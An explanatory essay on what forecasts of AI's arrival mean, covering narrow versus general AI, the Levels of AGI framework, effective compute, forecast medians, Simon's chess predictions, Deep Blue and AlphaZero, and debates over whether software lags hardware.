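# Narrow AI, general AI and the pace of software: what forecasts of AI's arrival are about

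## What "AI will happen" can mean

"AI will happen" is a forecast about artificial intelligence, the attempt to build machines that do what takes intelligence in people. Whether it is a good forecast depends on which machines the speaker means. Narrow AI, a system that does one task or a small family of tasks, however well, has existed for decades. The chess computer Deep Blue was a narrow AI, and so is AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein better than the top scientists can. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, and researchers disagree about whether it already exists. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026), Musser quotes one researcher who dates AGI's arrival to the first large language models (programs that learn from huge bodies of text to predict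 the next word) and others who think today's systems still lack something essential.

The word "AI" covers both narrow and general AI. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) defines the AI problem as building systems with general rather than specific intelligence. A reader who uses that definition and a reader who thinks of spam filters can disagree about whether AI exists even if they agree about what existing machines can do.

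The real trouble comes when an argument starts with one meaning and ends with the other:

> Machines have matched people at one task after another, so a machine that matches people at all of them is on its way.

Unlike the first, the second line depends on the premise that single tasks are steps towards general ability. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, lists this first among four fallacies behind overconfident forecasts. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called it the first-step fallacy, and his brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

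The monkey example shows that the argument has a gap, but it doesn't show that the gap can't be filled. Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who did most to spread the term AGI, wrote in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) that the field is far from a consensus on whether narrow AI and AGI lie on a continuum. Most of the older community around the AGI conferences, which began in 2006, assumed that general intelligence needs something different in kind. People won over more recently by deep learning tend to expect that step-by-step improvement of existing networks will produce it.

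Language models are the best evidence for the second view. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues in Musser's article that predicting the next word, though it looks very narrow, is a special task, because doing it well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, and a model that has those can attempt an open-ended range of other tasks. So some narrow tasks may lead to more general abilities. Which ones do is an empirical question, and a machine's mastery of a task does not by itself answer it. Mitchell identified this gap in the argument, and it remains even though her examples are partly out of date (in 2021 she still counted conversational companions among the technologies that had proved harder than promised).

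### Breadth and level

"General" describes how many things a system can do, not how well it does them. Musser points out that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. A forecaster who speaks only of "smarter" machines conflates breadth with ability.

"Position: Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, is the usual reference for distinguishing narrow from general AI. Its grid has a row for each level of performance and separate columns for narrow and general systems. The examples come from the paper, and the last column gives its assessment as of September 2023.

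| Level | Compared with people | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, the voice assistant | None yet |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the grammar checker | None yet |
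| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue; AlphaGo, which plays Go | None yet |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold; Stockfish, which plays chess | None yet |

These rows omit calculators because Morris and colleagues put them one level lower, under "No AI". Both they and Musser consider a calculator narrow, but they disagree about whether it belongs in the discussion.

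A system's rating depends on the level it reaches on most tasks. A system that is superhuman at mathematics and expert at programming, but no better than an unskilled person at most other things, is still an Emerging AGI. Morris and colleagues gave the chatbots of 2023 this rating because they found them competent at short essays and simple coding but weak at most other tasks. By this scheme, "AGI has arrived" was already true in 2023 if it meant Emerging AGI, the lowest level, but not if it meant Competent AGI, the next level, which they think is the closest match to what most earlier writers meant by the term.

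Two columns are a crude measure of breadth. AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and shogi, is in the narrow column with programs that play a single game. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use five degrees of generality instead in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, records their objection that Morris and colleagues treat breadth as a yes-or-no property. The objection seems right, but two columns are enough to distinguish getting better at chess from getting better at more things.

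### Minds, and the origin of the term AGI

Some texts use "weak AI" and "strong AI" to mean narrow and general AI, but the philosopher John Searle had used the terms differently. In a 1980 passage that Morris and colleagues quote, he described strong AI as the view that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind", and weak AI as the view that it is only a tool for studying one. His distinction is about whether the machine understands anything, while the distinction between narrow and general is about what it can do. A machine without a mind might do every job in the economy, so someone who rejects strong AI in Searle's sense can still forecast AGI for next year without contradiction.

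The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, written in 1997 by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. He applied the term to "AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can stand in for a person in practically any part of industrial or military operations. He added that they need not be conscious, and that what mattered was that they could replace people in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle.

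Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's paper. A few years later, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought this too provocative because, as he told MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud's paper. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-authored, dates the suggestion to 2001. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, remembers it as "2002 or so". He had also considered "strong AI" but disliked it, partly because of Searle and partly because it implies that every existing program, even Deep Blue, is "weak".

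The book defines AGI differently from Gubrud, as systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones. Its definition does not mention human performance. Early on, then, AGI could mean either a replacement for human labour or a flexible learner with no stated level of ability. According to Musser, the meaning has since shifted again, and many people now use the term for machines that surpass humans.

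### Other choices hidden in a forecast

Even a forecast that fixes the breadth and level of AI leaves much unspecified. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds three unstated parameters in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. A fuller list has at least five parameters.

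The first is whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues do not require it. By contrast, one of the five tests of general intelligence proposed by the psychologist Gary Marcus is to cook competently in an arbitrary kitchen. A system with no body could meet Morris and colleagues' requirements but fail this test.

Forecasts also differ in whether they are about one system or many. AGI is by definition a single system with many abilities. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the milestone in several surveys of AI researchers, is the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A thousand specialised machines could together meet that definition. It is getting harder to say what counts as one system, because a current product is usually a model plus a harness, the software around it that supplies prompts, tools and memory, and the model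 may call on other models. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system. They accept the awkward consequence that a model then looks more intelligent in a better harness, much as a person might with a calculator.

Whether a system matches human performance depends on which humans it is compared with. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question, while Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For example, most adults in an English-speaking country cannot translate Portuguese into English at all, so a poor translation program would beat the median of a representative sample there but do worse than nearly every translator.

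Forecasters also differ over whether a machine must be in use or merely able to do the work. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues object that this standard seems to imply deployment, which law, custom or caution may delay for years after the technical problem is solved. They would count ability alone. The HLMI definition also takes cost into account, so a machine that does a day's legal work flawlessly for $5,000 does not meet it if a lawyer charges $1,000.

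These choices can reverse a verdict even when the evidence stays the same. Using sources from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several families of definition. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under those based on a ladder of capabilities, psychometric profiles or efficiency in learning new skills, and the economic definitions could not settle it without evidence that machines were replacing labour. One person selected the definitions and did all the scoring, so this is a clear illustration rather than a measurement.

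### Spending, hardware and algorithms

Forecasters who want a date need something to extrapolate, and many choose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. They count it in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation. A larger total can come from more money or from better chips, and better methods can make the same total go further. The three factors multiply:

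effective compute = dollars spent × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

The first two factors give the physical compute. The third converts it into the compute that the methods of some base year would have needed for the same result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory spends $1 million on a training run in the base year, when a dollar buys 10^17 operations. The run uses 10^23 FLOP, and algorithmic efficiency is 1 by definition. We can now change one factor at a time.

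- Spending: the laboratory pays $2 million for a run on the same chips with the same methods. Effective compute doubles, and nobody has invented anything.
- Hardware progress, which is growth in the computation a dollar buys: a new chip delivers 3 × 10^17 operations per dollar. The original $1 million now goes three times as far.
- Algorithmic progress, which lets a program reach the same result with less computation: a new training method matches the old model's test score with a quarter of the operations. Each operation is worth four old ones, so efficiency rises to 4.

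If all three happen together, effective compute grows by a factor of 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, to 2.4 × 10^24 base-year FLOP, although the chips perform only 6 × 10^23 operations.

Keeping the factors separate matters because they can stall for different reasons. Spending can jump within a year but is limited by what investors will pay, while chips and methods depend on engineering and research. In the example, physical compute grew sixfold. A forecaster who attributed all of that to better chips would expect the same growth after budgets froze, when it would in fact fall to threefold.

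The identity assumes that the fourfold saving holds for large models as well as small ones, which needs checking. It also does not readily account for software that does something the old methods could not have done with any amount of computation. Finally, effective compute is only an input, so using it to forecast a date for AGI requires a further assumption about how much is enough, and for what breadth and level of ability.

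### Medians and resolution criteria

Careful forecasters give probabilities rather than a single date. Suppose one gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 75% by 2070, and a 15% chance of never arriving. Her median forecast is 2040, because she thinks AGI is as likely as not to arrive by then. She would not be surprised if it came in 2033 or 2080, so 2040 is not a prediction of the year it will arrive. In Mitchell's summary of surveys from 2016 and 2018, the median respondent likewise gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by some point between 2040 and 2060, with wide disagreement in both directions.

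Two forecasters can share a median and disagree about nearly everything else, for instance if one thinks AGI by 2030 is almost impossible and the other gives it 30%. The median also depends on any conditions attached to the question. If the imaginary forecaster considers only the worlds in which AGI comes at some point, her 15% for "never" drops out and her median moves to the date she originally gave 42.5%, which is about 2038 if her probability rises evenly through the 2030s. A single outcome shows little about whether she was right. If AGI came in 2029, she would have given that a little under 10%, but events with that probability do sometimes happen. Checking her judgement takes many forecasts, to see whether the things she calls 10% likely happen about a tenth of the time.

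A forecast can be checked only if people can agree afterwards on whether the event took place. Resolution criteria are the written conditions that decide this. "AI will match humans by 2030" has none. A usable version might name ten tests, require one publicly available system to beat the median of 200 randomly chosen adults on each of them under the same time limits, and appoint a judge. The drawback of such precise criteria is that a developer could build a system that passes those ten tests and does little else, and the question would then resolve "yes" on a fairly narrow machine.

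Morris and colleagues encountered this problem and left it unresolved. They write that testers can show a system is not an AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Showing that it is one requires a broad set of tasks, which testers must keep renewing, and a pass mark. They expect the mark to be very high but probably below 100%, because people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. They decline to name a figure, though anyone who writes a forecasting question about AGI has to name one.

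## Computer chess and the first forecasts of general intelligence

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, made two forecasts that people still quote to criticize the field. His forecast about chess, a single task, came true about thirty years late, and his forecast about all human work had not come true by the date he gave.

### What Simon forecast

On 14 November 1957 Simon gave an address to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had prepared it with Allen Newell, his collaborator at the Carnegie Institute of Technology and the RAND Corporation, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Simon predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition". He also predicted that over the same period a computer would prove an important new theorem and write music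 that critics took seriously, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

Simon went further in the same address, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes at length. He expected the range of problems that machines could handle to become "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied", but gave no date more specific than "a visible future".

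Simon soon made a forecast with a date. Writers usually place it in 1965, as RealClearBooks' *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) does, the year his book *The shape of automation for men and management* appeared. But Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their originals for the funder Open Philanthropy, found it in a 1960 essay, "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", which the 1965 book reprinted. The earlier date moves the forecast's deadline from 1985 to 1980.

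In context, Simon's prediction that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" was about what was technologically possible. He expected comparative advantage to determine which work people and machines actually did. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him, because her time is worth more in court. Similarly, Simon thought people would keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, such as manual work in rough surroundings, some kinds of unprogrammed problem solving, and face-to-face service.

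Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was forecasting anything like HLMI. He is right about cost, since HLMI requires machines to be cheaper than people as well as better, and Simon did not claim they would be cheaper. But comparative advantage doesn't limit what machines can do, and it could leave people with jobs even if machines were better at everything. Taken literally, Simon's sentence is a forecast that machines would be able to do the full range of human work, whatever they cost, and nothing built by 1980 or 1985 came near that. R1, the first successful commercial expert system (a program that applies the rules of a human specialist), was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, but all it did was configure orders for new computers.

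The essay's economic predictions did much better. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judges that Simon's predictions about the division of labour between people and machines "hold up remarkably well".

Other founders shared Simon's optimism. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosive development in science by 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine is a less reliable source. It reported that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser found plain errors elsewhere in the article.

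Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was more cautious. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they came at all. Shannon had worked on computer chess in 1949, so not everyone who worked on it shared Simon's timetable.

### Why chess looked like a test of thinking

In the 1950s, the only known good chess players were people, who can also do many other things. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* cites this as the reason people first assumed that a computer would have to master thinking before it could play chess.

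The size of the game seemed to support the assumption. Shannon estimated that finding perfect moves by listing every possible game would require examining about 10^120 games, which Dr. Dobb's notes is more than the number of atoms in the known universe. No computer could examine that many. A good player must consider only the few moves that matter, and choosing them looked like judgement.

Simon and Newell also had a theoretical reason to care about chess. They thought they were close to a theory of how people use heuristics, or rules of thumb, to solve problems that have no known step-by-step method. With their colleague Cliff Shaw, they wrote a chess program meant to imitate how grandmasters play. If such a program had become champion, it would have been good evidence for their theory, which was supposed to apply well beyond chess. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, whom Muehlhauser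 quotes, describe the same faith among the first AI researchers generally, who believed that certain principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour and that a researcher could isolate them in chess as easily as anywhere else.

Not everyone believed the forecast, even about chess. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* includes a recollection by someone who had read the articles on the RAND program and laughed at the ten-year forecast because he "knew too much about chess".

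### How Deep Blue won

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in a six-game match. The win came twenty-nine and a half years after Simon's deadline of November 1967. On a strict reading, the win might not count, because the match was an exhibition and Deep Blue never held the title. Few people have insisted on this, and programs have since become far stronger than any human player.

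Deep Blue relied on search, rather than playing as Simon and Newell had imagined. It worked through possible moves, replies and further moves, then chose the line that turned out best if the opponent also played well. Suppose a program is comparing two moves and scores positions from its own point of view. Move A allows two replies, which lead to positions worth +5 and −2. Move B also allows two, which lead to positions worth +1 and +2. The opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program, so A is worth −2 and B is worth +1, and the program plays B.

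The program can skip some of this work. If it searches B first, it has a move worth at least +1, so it can drop A as soon as it finds the reply that leads to −2, without checking A's other replies. Programmers call this alpha-beta pruning, and it never changes the move chosen. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so without pruning, each extra level of search (one move by one side) multiplies the work by about 35. With pruning, if the program happens to try the best moves first, the factor falls to about the square root of 35, or about 6. That agrees with a working estimate by the computer-chess writers David Levy and Monty Newborn that a sixfold increase in speed allows one more level of search.

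A chess program usually has to stop searching long before checkmate, so it needs a way to score unfinished positions. Its evaluation function does this by adding up weighted features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. Deep Blue's function had about 8,000 features, according to its designers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu. The team, with help from grandmasters, built a good deal of human chess knowledge into the machine.

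Deep Blue's speed came from 480 purpose-built chess chips, which IBM's engineers attached to a 30-processor supercomputer. The chips generated moves and evaluated positions in circuitry, and together they could examine about 200 million positions a second. At that rate, Deep Blue could examine 36 billion positions in three minutes, enough by the sixfold rule to search thirteen or fourteen levels deep. In practice, it searched some lines less deeply and followed forcing sequences, such as series of captures, much further.

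This design could not draft a letter or recognise a face, and it would have needed new chips and a new evaluation function to play draughts. For chess, a partial search with a fairly crude score at the end of each line was enough if the machine was fast. People had thought a machine would need human-like judgement because Shannon's number, an estimate of the number of possible chess games, was too large for a complete search.

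Some people still drew general conclusions from the match. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec treated it as a measurement of brainpower. He had estimated the brain's computing power by extrapolating from the retina, and he argued that Deep Blue's near parity with Kasparov fitted the estimate if Kasparov applied his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. But he offered that efficiency only as plausible, and a different value would have implied a different estimate of the brain's computing power, so the match gave his estimate little independent support.

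### Hardware and software in chess strength

Chess players are rated on a common scale of strength, so we can estimate how much of a machine's improvement came from faster computers and how much from better programs. On the Elo scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%, counting a draw as half a win. A player rated 50 points above should score about 57%.

Grace (2013) found in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a report for MIRI, that chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. Her estimates of the effect of hardware were very noisy but consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the gain.

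The annual gain of 50 points helps to explain why Simon's forecast was so far off. If the best machine of 1997 played at about 2,800, close to Kasparov's rating, subtracting 50 points a year puts the best machine of 1967 at about 1,300, the level of a casual club player. This projection is rough, but it fits Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 claim that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". RealClearBooks concedes that he was right at the time.

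To separate the two causes, an experimenter has to change one and hold the other fixed. Grace collected several comparisons of this kind.

| What changed | What stayed fixed | Gain in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| One extra level of search, worth about six times the speed | The program, Belle | About 200 between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, less above that |
| The test computer: twice the processor speed, four times the cores, 64-bit instead of 32-bit | The programs on a Swedish rating list | 120 on average |
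| Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006, replaced by Rybka 4.1 | The hardware | About 200 |
| Rybka 1.1 replaced by Komodo, the best program in 2013 on the same number of processors | The hardware | 256 |

Ken Thompson ran the Belle experiment in the 1970s by playing versions of his program against each other. Levy and Newborn thought the historical record confirmed his result, because the best programs gained 200 rating points with each extra level of search between 1978 and 1989. Grace objects that this would mean software contributed almost nothing in those eleven years. Most of the programs were also rated above 2,000 by then, the range in which Belle's gains had begun to shrink.

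The Swedish list offers the closest thing to a test of old programs on a new machine. Its organisers changed their test computer in 2008, just as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead, and the top rating rose sharply. Two other lists, whose organisers had not changed hardware, also recorded a large jump for Rybka, which suggests that the new computer did not cause the whole Swedish jump. The Swedish jump was larger than the others by roughly 120 points, which is how much the average program on the Swedish list gained.

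Even the 120 points are hard to divide among their causes. Grace puts the move to 64-bit at about 30 points and each doubling of processors at 30 to 60, so quadrupling the cores accounts for 60 to 120. That leaves at most 30 points for doubling the processor speed, while the folklore figure on chess programmers' forums is 60.

These differences affect the estimate that hardware supplied half the gain. If processor speed doubled every two years, hardware would supply 30 of the 50 points a year at 60 points per doubling. Belle's 200 points for a sixfold speed-up works out to about 77 per doubling, or 39 a year, but the Swedish figure gives at most 15 a year. The hardware share could therefore be anything from under a third to over three-quarters. Nobody has measured it well, but "about half" is a reasonable middle value.

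The equal-hardware comparisons show that better programs alone can add hundreds of points. But they are a poor guide to the usual pace of improvement, because nearly all the progress after 2006 came in a single jump. Progress may not divide cleanly between hardware and software, since the value of a faster computer depends on the program. A program that wastes its search on bad moves gains less from extra speed than one that prunes them.

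### One learning method, three games

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, replaced the handwritten evaluation function with a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers). David Silver and his colleagues gave the program the rules of a game but no human games to study. Given a position, the network produced a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who would win. A search used these outputs to choose which lines of play to examine.

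The network began with random numbers, so its early play was nearly random. AlphaZero played millions of games against itself. After each batch, the training procedure adjusted the network so that its move probabilities were closer to the search's choices and its estimates were closer to the games' results. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network better examples to learn from.

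DeepMind's AlphaZero used this method to play chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. In a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, then among the strongest conventional programs, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. It needed far less search per move than Deep Blue because it evaluated positions far better, which is closer to what people in the 1950s had expected of a chess machine.

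Hardware still mattered, however. DeepMind reported that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but it used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the practice games. One chip would have needed more than two years. Much of the computation had moved from the match to the training beforehand, which a count of positions searched per second does not include.

AlphaZero's method was more general than anything in Deep Blue, but each trained system was still narrow. DeepMind trained a separate network from scratch for each game, and what the chess network learned was no help at Go. The method also relied on features that chess, shogi and Go share but most work lacks. The rules are exact, both players see the whole board, every game ends in a clear result, and a computer can play millions of practice games at no risk. A manager settling a dispute between two employees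 has none of these. Simon made a similar distinction in 1957, when he said that most of the decisions executives face are ill-structured.

### The AI effect

After Deep Blue's victory, critics said that the machine had used brute force and had not understood chess. Their complaint is an example of the AI effect, in which people stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. A saying that goes back to the computer scientist Larry Tesler defines AI as "whatever hasn't been done yet". Reading printed text and recognising speech were also once central problems of AI, but came to be seen as ordinary engineering.

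Many AI researchers think this is unfair. They say the critics set a test, a machine passed it, and the critics then claimed the test had never counted. If critics do this every time, no achievement could persuade them, and their denial that machines are intelligent no longer depends on evidence.

The charge of moving the goalposts fits some critics, but it doesn't fit the history of chess well. The founders of AI had said most firmly that chess would lead to the core of human thought. Dreyfus, their best-known opponent, had argued that success on such problems would not carry over to the rest of intelligence. He sometimes overstated his case, but Muehlhauser, who had expected to find Dreyfus's 1965 critique poor, concluded that it was largely correct about the methods of the time. Someone who never accepted chess as a test of general intelligence is not moving the goalposts by being unimpressed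 with Deep Blue.

Second Thoughts defends the other reading, that chess was never good evidence of generality and that people could learn this only by building a machine that won. A test separates two hypotheses only if they predict different results. In 1957 it seemed very unlikely that a machine without general intelligence could win at chess, so a win would have been strong evidence of general intelligence. Deep Blue showed that a narrow machine could win. After that, another win was almost no evidence either way, and it was reasonable to stop counting it as evidence.

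If solving a task always shows that the task was too narrow, this defence protects the sceptic from every possible result, just as the researchers complain. Sceptics can avoid this problem by examining how a system solved the task. Critics of Deep Blue could point to its search and evaluation function and explain why neither would help with anything except chess. A critic who cannot give that kind of explanation for a new system has much weaker grounds for dismissing what it has done.

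Language models make such explanations harder to give, because one model can pass tests in many subjects. Second Thoughts attempted an explanation for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. The essay attributed GPT-4's good performance in a school biology exam, which people thought required substantial reasoning, to shallow reasoning combined with an enormous store of knowledge. It added that the tests models were then passing were much alike, since each consisted of short problems that a newcomer could attempt without background. That was a fair description of the tests of 2023, but later models do long tasks with many steps, and a sceptic needs a different argument for them. The dispute over the September 2026 claim that AGI has arrived is partly about whether anyone has such an argument.

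## The claim that software lags behind hardware

Better programs and faster computers seem to have contributed about equally to progress in chess. Many writers on AI have thought that chess is unusual in this way, and that software generally improves far more slowly than hardware. If they are right, forecasters who extrapolate from hardware progress alone will predict AI too early, because fast enough computers will exist long before anyone knows how to program them to think.

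In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year. People now use "Moore's Law" more loosely, to mean that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every year or two. Programmers saw no similar progress in their own work. The software engineer Frederick Brooks argued in "No Silver Bullet" (1987) that no single development would bring even a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. He thought the hardest part of programming was deciding exactly what a complicated program should do, and that better tools did little to speed this up. In 1995 Niklaus Wirth, who designed the programming language Pascal, popularised Wirth's law, the gloomier claim that software slows down more quickly than hardware speeds up.

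### Lanier's complaint

In 2000, Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his work on virtual reality, turned complaints like these into an argument about AI in *One Half a Manifesto*, published by Edge. He was answering people who expected Moore's Law to improve the quality of computer systems as well as their speed. He replied that programmers do not write much better software as computers get much faster, which he called the "Great Shame of computer science". He even saw a "reverse Moore's Law", in which programs grow until they use up the added capacity of new machines. He admitted that this was not entirely fair, since speech recognition and translation had improved.

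Lanier mainly blamed brittleness for software's lag behind hardware. A small error can stop a program, whereas a living thing would keep working slightly less well. Large programs also fill up with old code that is impractical to replace, and everything new has to fit around it. Lanier (2001), in *The Central Metaphor of Everything?*, gave the computer file as an example. Until the early 1980s some designers thought computers should not have files at all, and the first, unreleased version of the Macintosh had none. Then Unix, Apple and Microsoft all settled on files, and Lanier doubted that anyone could now undo the decision.

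He also gave an example from his own laptops. Around 1990, a program took about an hour to index his files so that he could search them by content. Ten years later, on a far faster laptop, indexing ran overnight. This is partly because many methods take more than twice as long when the amount of data doubles. Suppose, for illustration, that the new laptop is 100 times faster but holds 100 times as many files. If the work grows in proportion to the number of files, indexing still takes an hour. If it grows with the square of that number, there is 10,000 times as much work, and indexing takes 100 hours. The slowdown therefore does not show that the indexing program had become worse, because it had much more to index.

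Lanier saw no evidence that Moore's Law could overcome these problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". He left open whether programmers were doing a bad job or large software is difficult by nature. He compared the second possibility to evolution, in which quick changes are small. Germs quickly become resistant to a new drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

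### Kurzweil's reply

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor of speech-recognition software, is the best-known forecaster of the "singularity", a point at which machine intelligence transforms human life. In *One Half an Argument*, his reply to Lanier on Edge, he conceded that software was improving more slowly than hardware. He estimated that software development productivity doubles about every six years, while the price-performance of processors was then doubling about every year.

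Over 24 years, software productivity that doubles every six years doubles four times, a 16-fold gain, while hardware that doubles every year improves by a factor of about 17 million. By Kurzweil's own figures, hardware's gain would be about a million times larger. He answered only that software productivity was also growing exponentially, which is true of anything with a constant doubling time, however long.

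His evidence for the six-year doubling time was personal. He had been writing software for forty years, and said that three or four people could now do in a few months what had taken at least a dozen people at least a year 25 years earlier. If "a few months" means three, this is roughly 10 person-months in place of 144, a 14-fold gain. A six-year doubling time implies an 18-fold gain over the same period, so the estimate at least fits the anecdote. He also compared two speech-recognition packages. The 1985 package cost $5,000, recognized 1,000 words and could not handle continuous speech, while the newer one cost $50, recognized 100,000 words and could. But the newer package also ran on a much faster computer, so the comparison does not separate software gains from hardware gains.

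Kurzweil agreed that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level AI, but he still expected it to arrive because he thought programmers could copy the human brain instead of inventing an intelligence themselves. Lloyd Watts had already modelled more than a dozen brain regions involved in hearing, and a speech recogniser with his models at its front end could pick out one speaker against background sounds. Kurzweil thought it conservative to expect detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years. In response to the objection that software is brittle, he argued that neural networks and other self-organising methods can develop complex behaviour that their designers never wrote down rule by rule.

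In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil relied more on brain research. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs his argument in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. He argued that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year, that databases of brain information were doubling about as fast, and that working models followed soon after the data. He concluded that the software would be ready by 2029. AI Impacts objects that he never compares this growth with the growth of hardware or measures it in years, so his argument doesn't show that the software would arrive on time. Doubling a scanner's resolution also doesn't necessarily double our understanding of the brain.

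### Allen's complexity brake

In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in "The Singularity Isn't Near", an article for *MIT Technology Review*, that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out their reasoning. In their view, human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain scientifically, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain would require research to speed up enormously, but scientific progress is irregular and shows no sign of speeding up that much. Duplicating a brain would require knowing how its parts behave as well as having a good scan. AI research was a long way from building an equivalent from scratch, and it was not improving exponentially.

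Allen and Greaves called the main obstacle the "complexity brake". *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their argument that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", because the more closely researchers look, the more variation they find among neurons. If so, exponential growth in data could bring only steady or slowing growth in understanding.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen appeared not to have read the 2005 book and had cited only an essay from 2001. A criticism from AI Impacts applies to both men, since neither had a measure of progress in brain science or AI. Someone who knows only that progress is slow and that much remains to be done cannot tell whether 2045 is too early.

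Allen assumed that programmers would need a scientific understanding of human cognition before they could write human-level software. That premise is weaker now that developers have built language models with a broad range of abilities by training neural networks on text, without any such understanding. Slow progress in brain science is therefore not in itself a reason to expect slow progress in AI, although this does not show that the same approach will produce AGI. Kurzweil's remark about self-organising methods has held up better than his plan to model the brain region by region.

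### Three kinds of software progress

Lanier, Kurzweil and Allen were partly arguing about different things, because "software progress" can mean at least three things. One is productivity, as when new tools let one programmer write a payroll program in a month instead of a year. Another is efficiency, or algorithmic progress, as when a better method lets the program do the same payroll with half the computation. The third is a new ability, such as negotiating a pay rise with an employee, which neither of the other gains would give the program. A new ability depends on whether anyone has a method that works at all.

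Brooks was writing about productivity, and so was Kurzweil when he gave his six-year doubling time. Wirth's law is about efficiency. Allen and Greaves were asking about new abilities, and Kurzweil's plan to copy the brain addressed the same question. Lanier draws a conclusion about new abilities from evidence about unproductive programmers and slow programs. He may be right, but the evidence is indirect, because a team might write wasteful code, late and over budget, for a program that does something no program has done before.

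In *Intelligence is not Artificial*, Scaruffi (2018) writes that the forecasts that proved too cautious were mostly about hardware and the ones that proved too hopeful were mostly about software. He thought it was hard to name a program of 2018 that nobody could have written fifty years earlier in the programming language Fortran, given enough money and the necessary hardware. But this test is far too strict, because in principle a programmer can write any program in Fortran. People in 1968 lacked the knowledge of which program to write. Scaruffi also remarked that no software could yet write other software, which is no longer true.

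Productivity is the least disputed of the three. Brooks, Lanier and Kurzweil all thought it grew far more slowly than computing power, though they relied only on experience and a few examples. It now matters less to AI forecasts because neural networks get their abilities mostly from training, rather than from code that programmers write line by line. Of the three, researchers have measured only efficiency.

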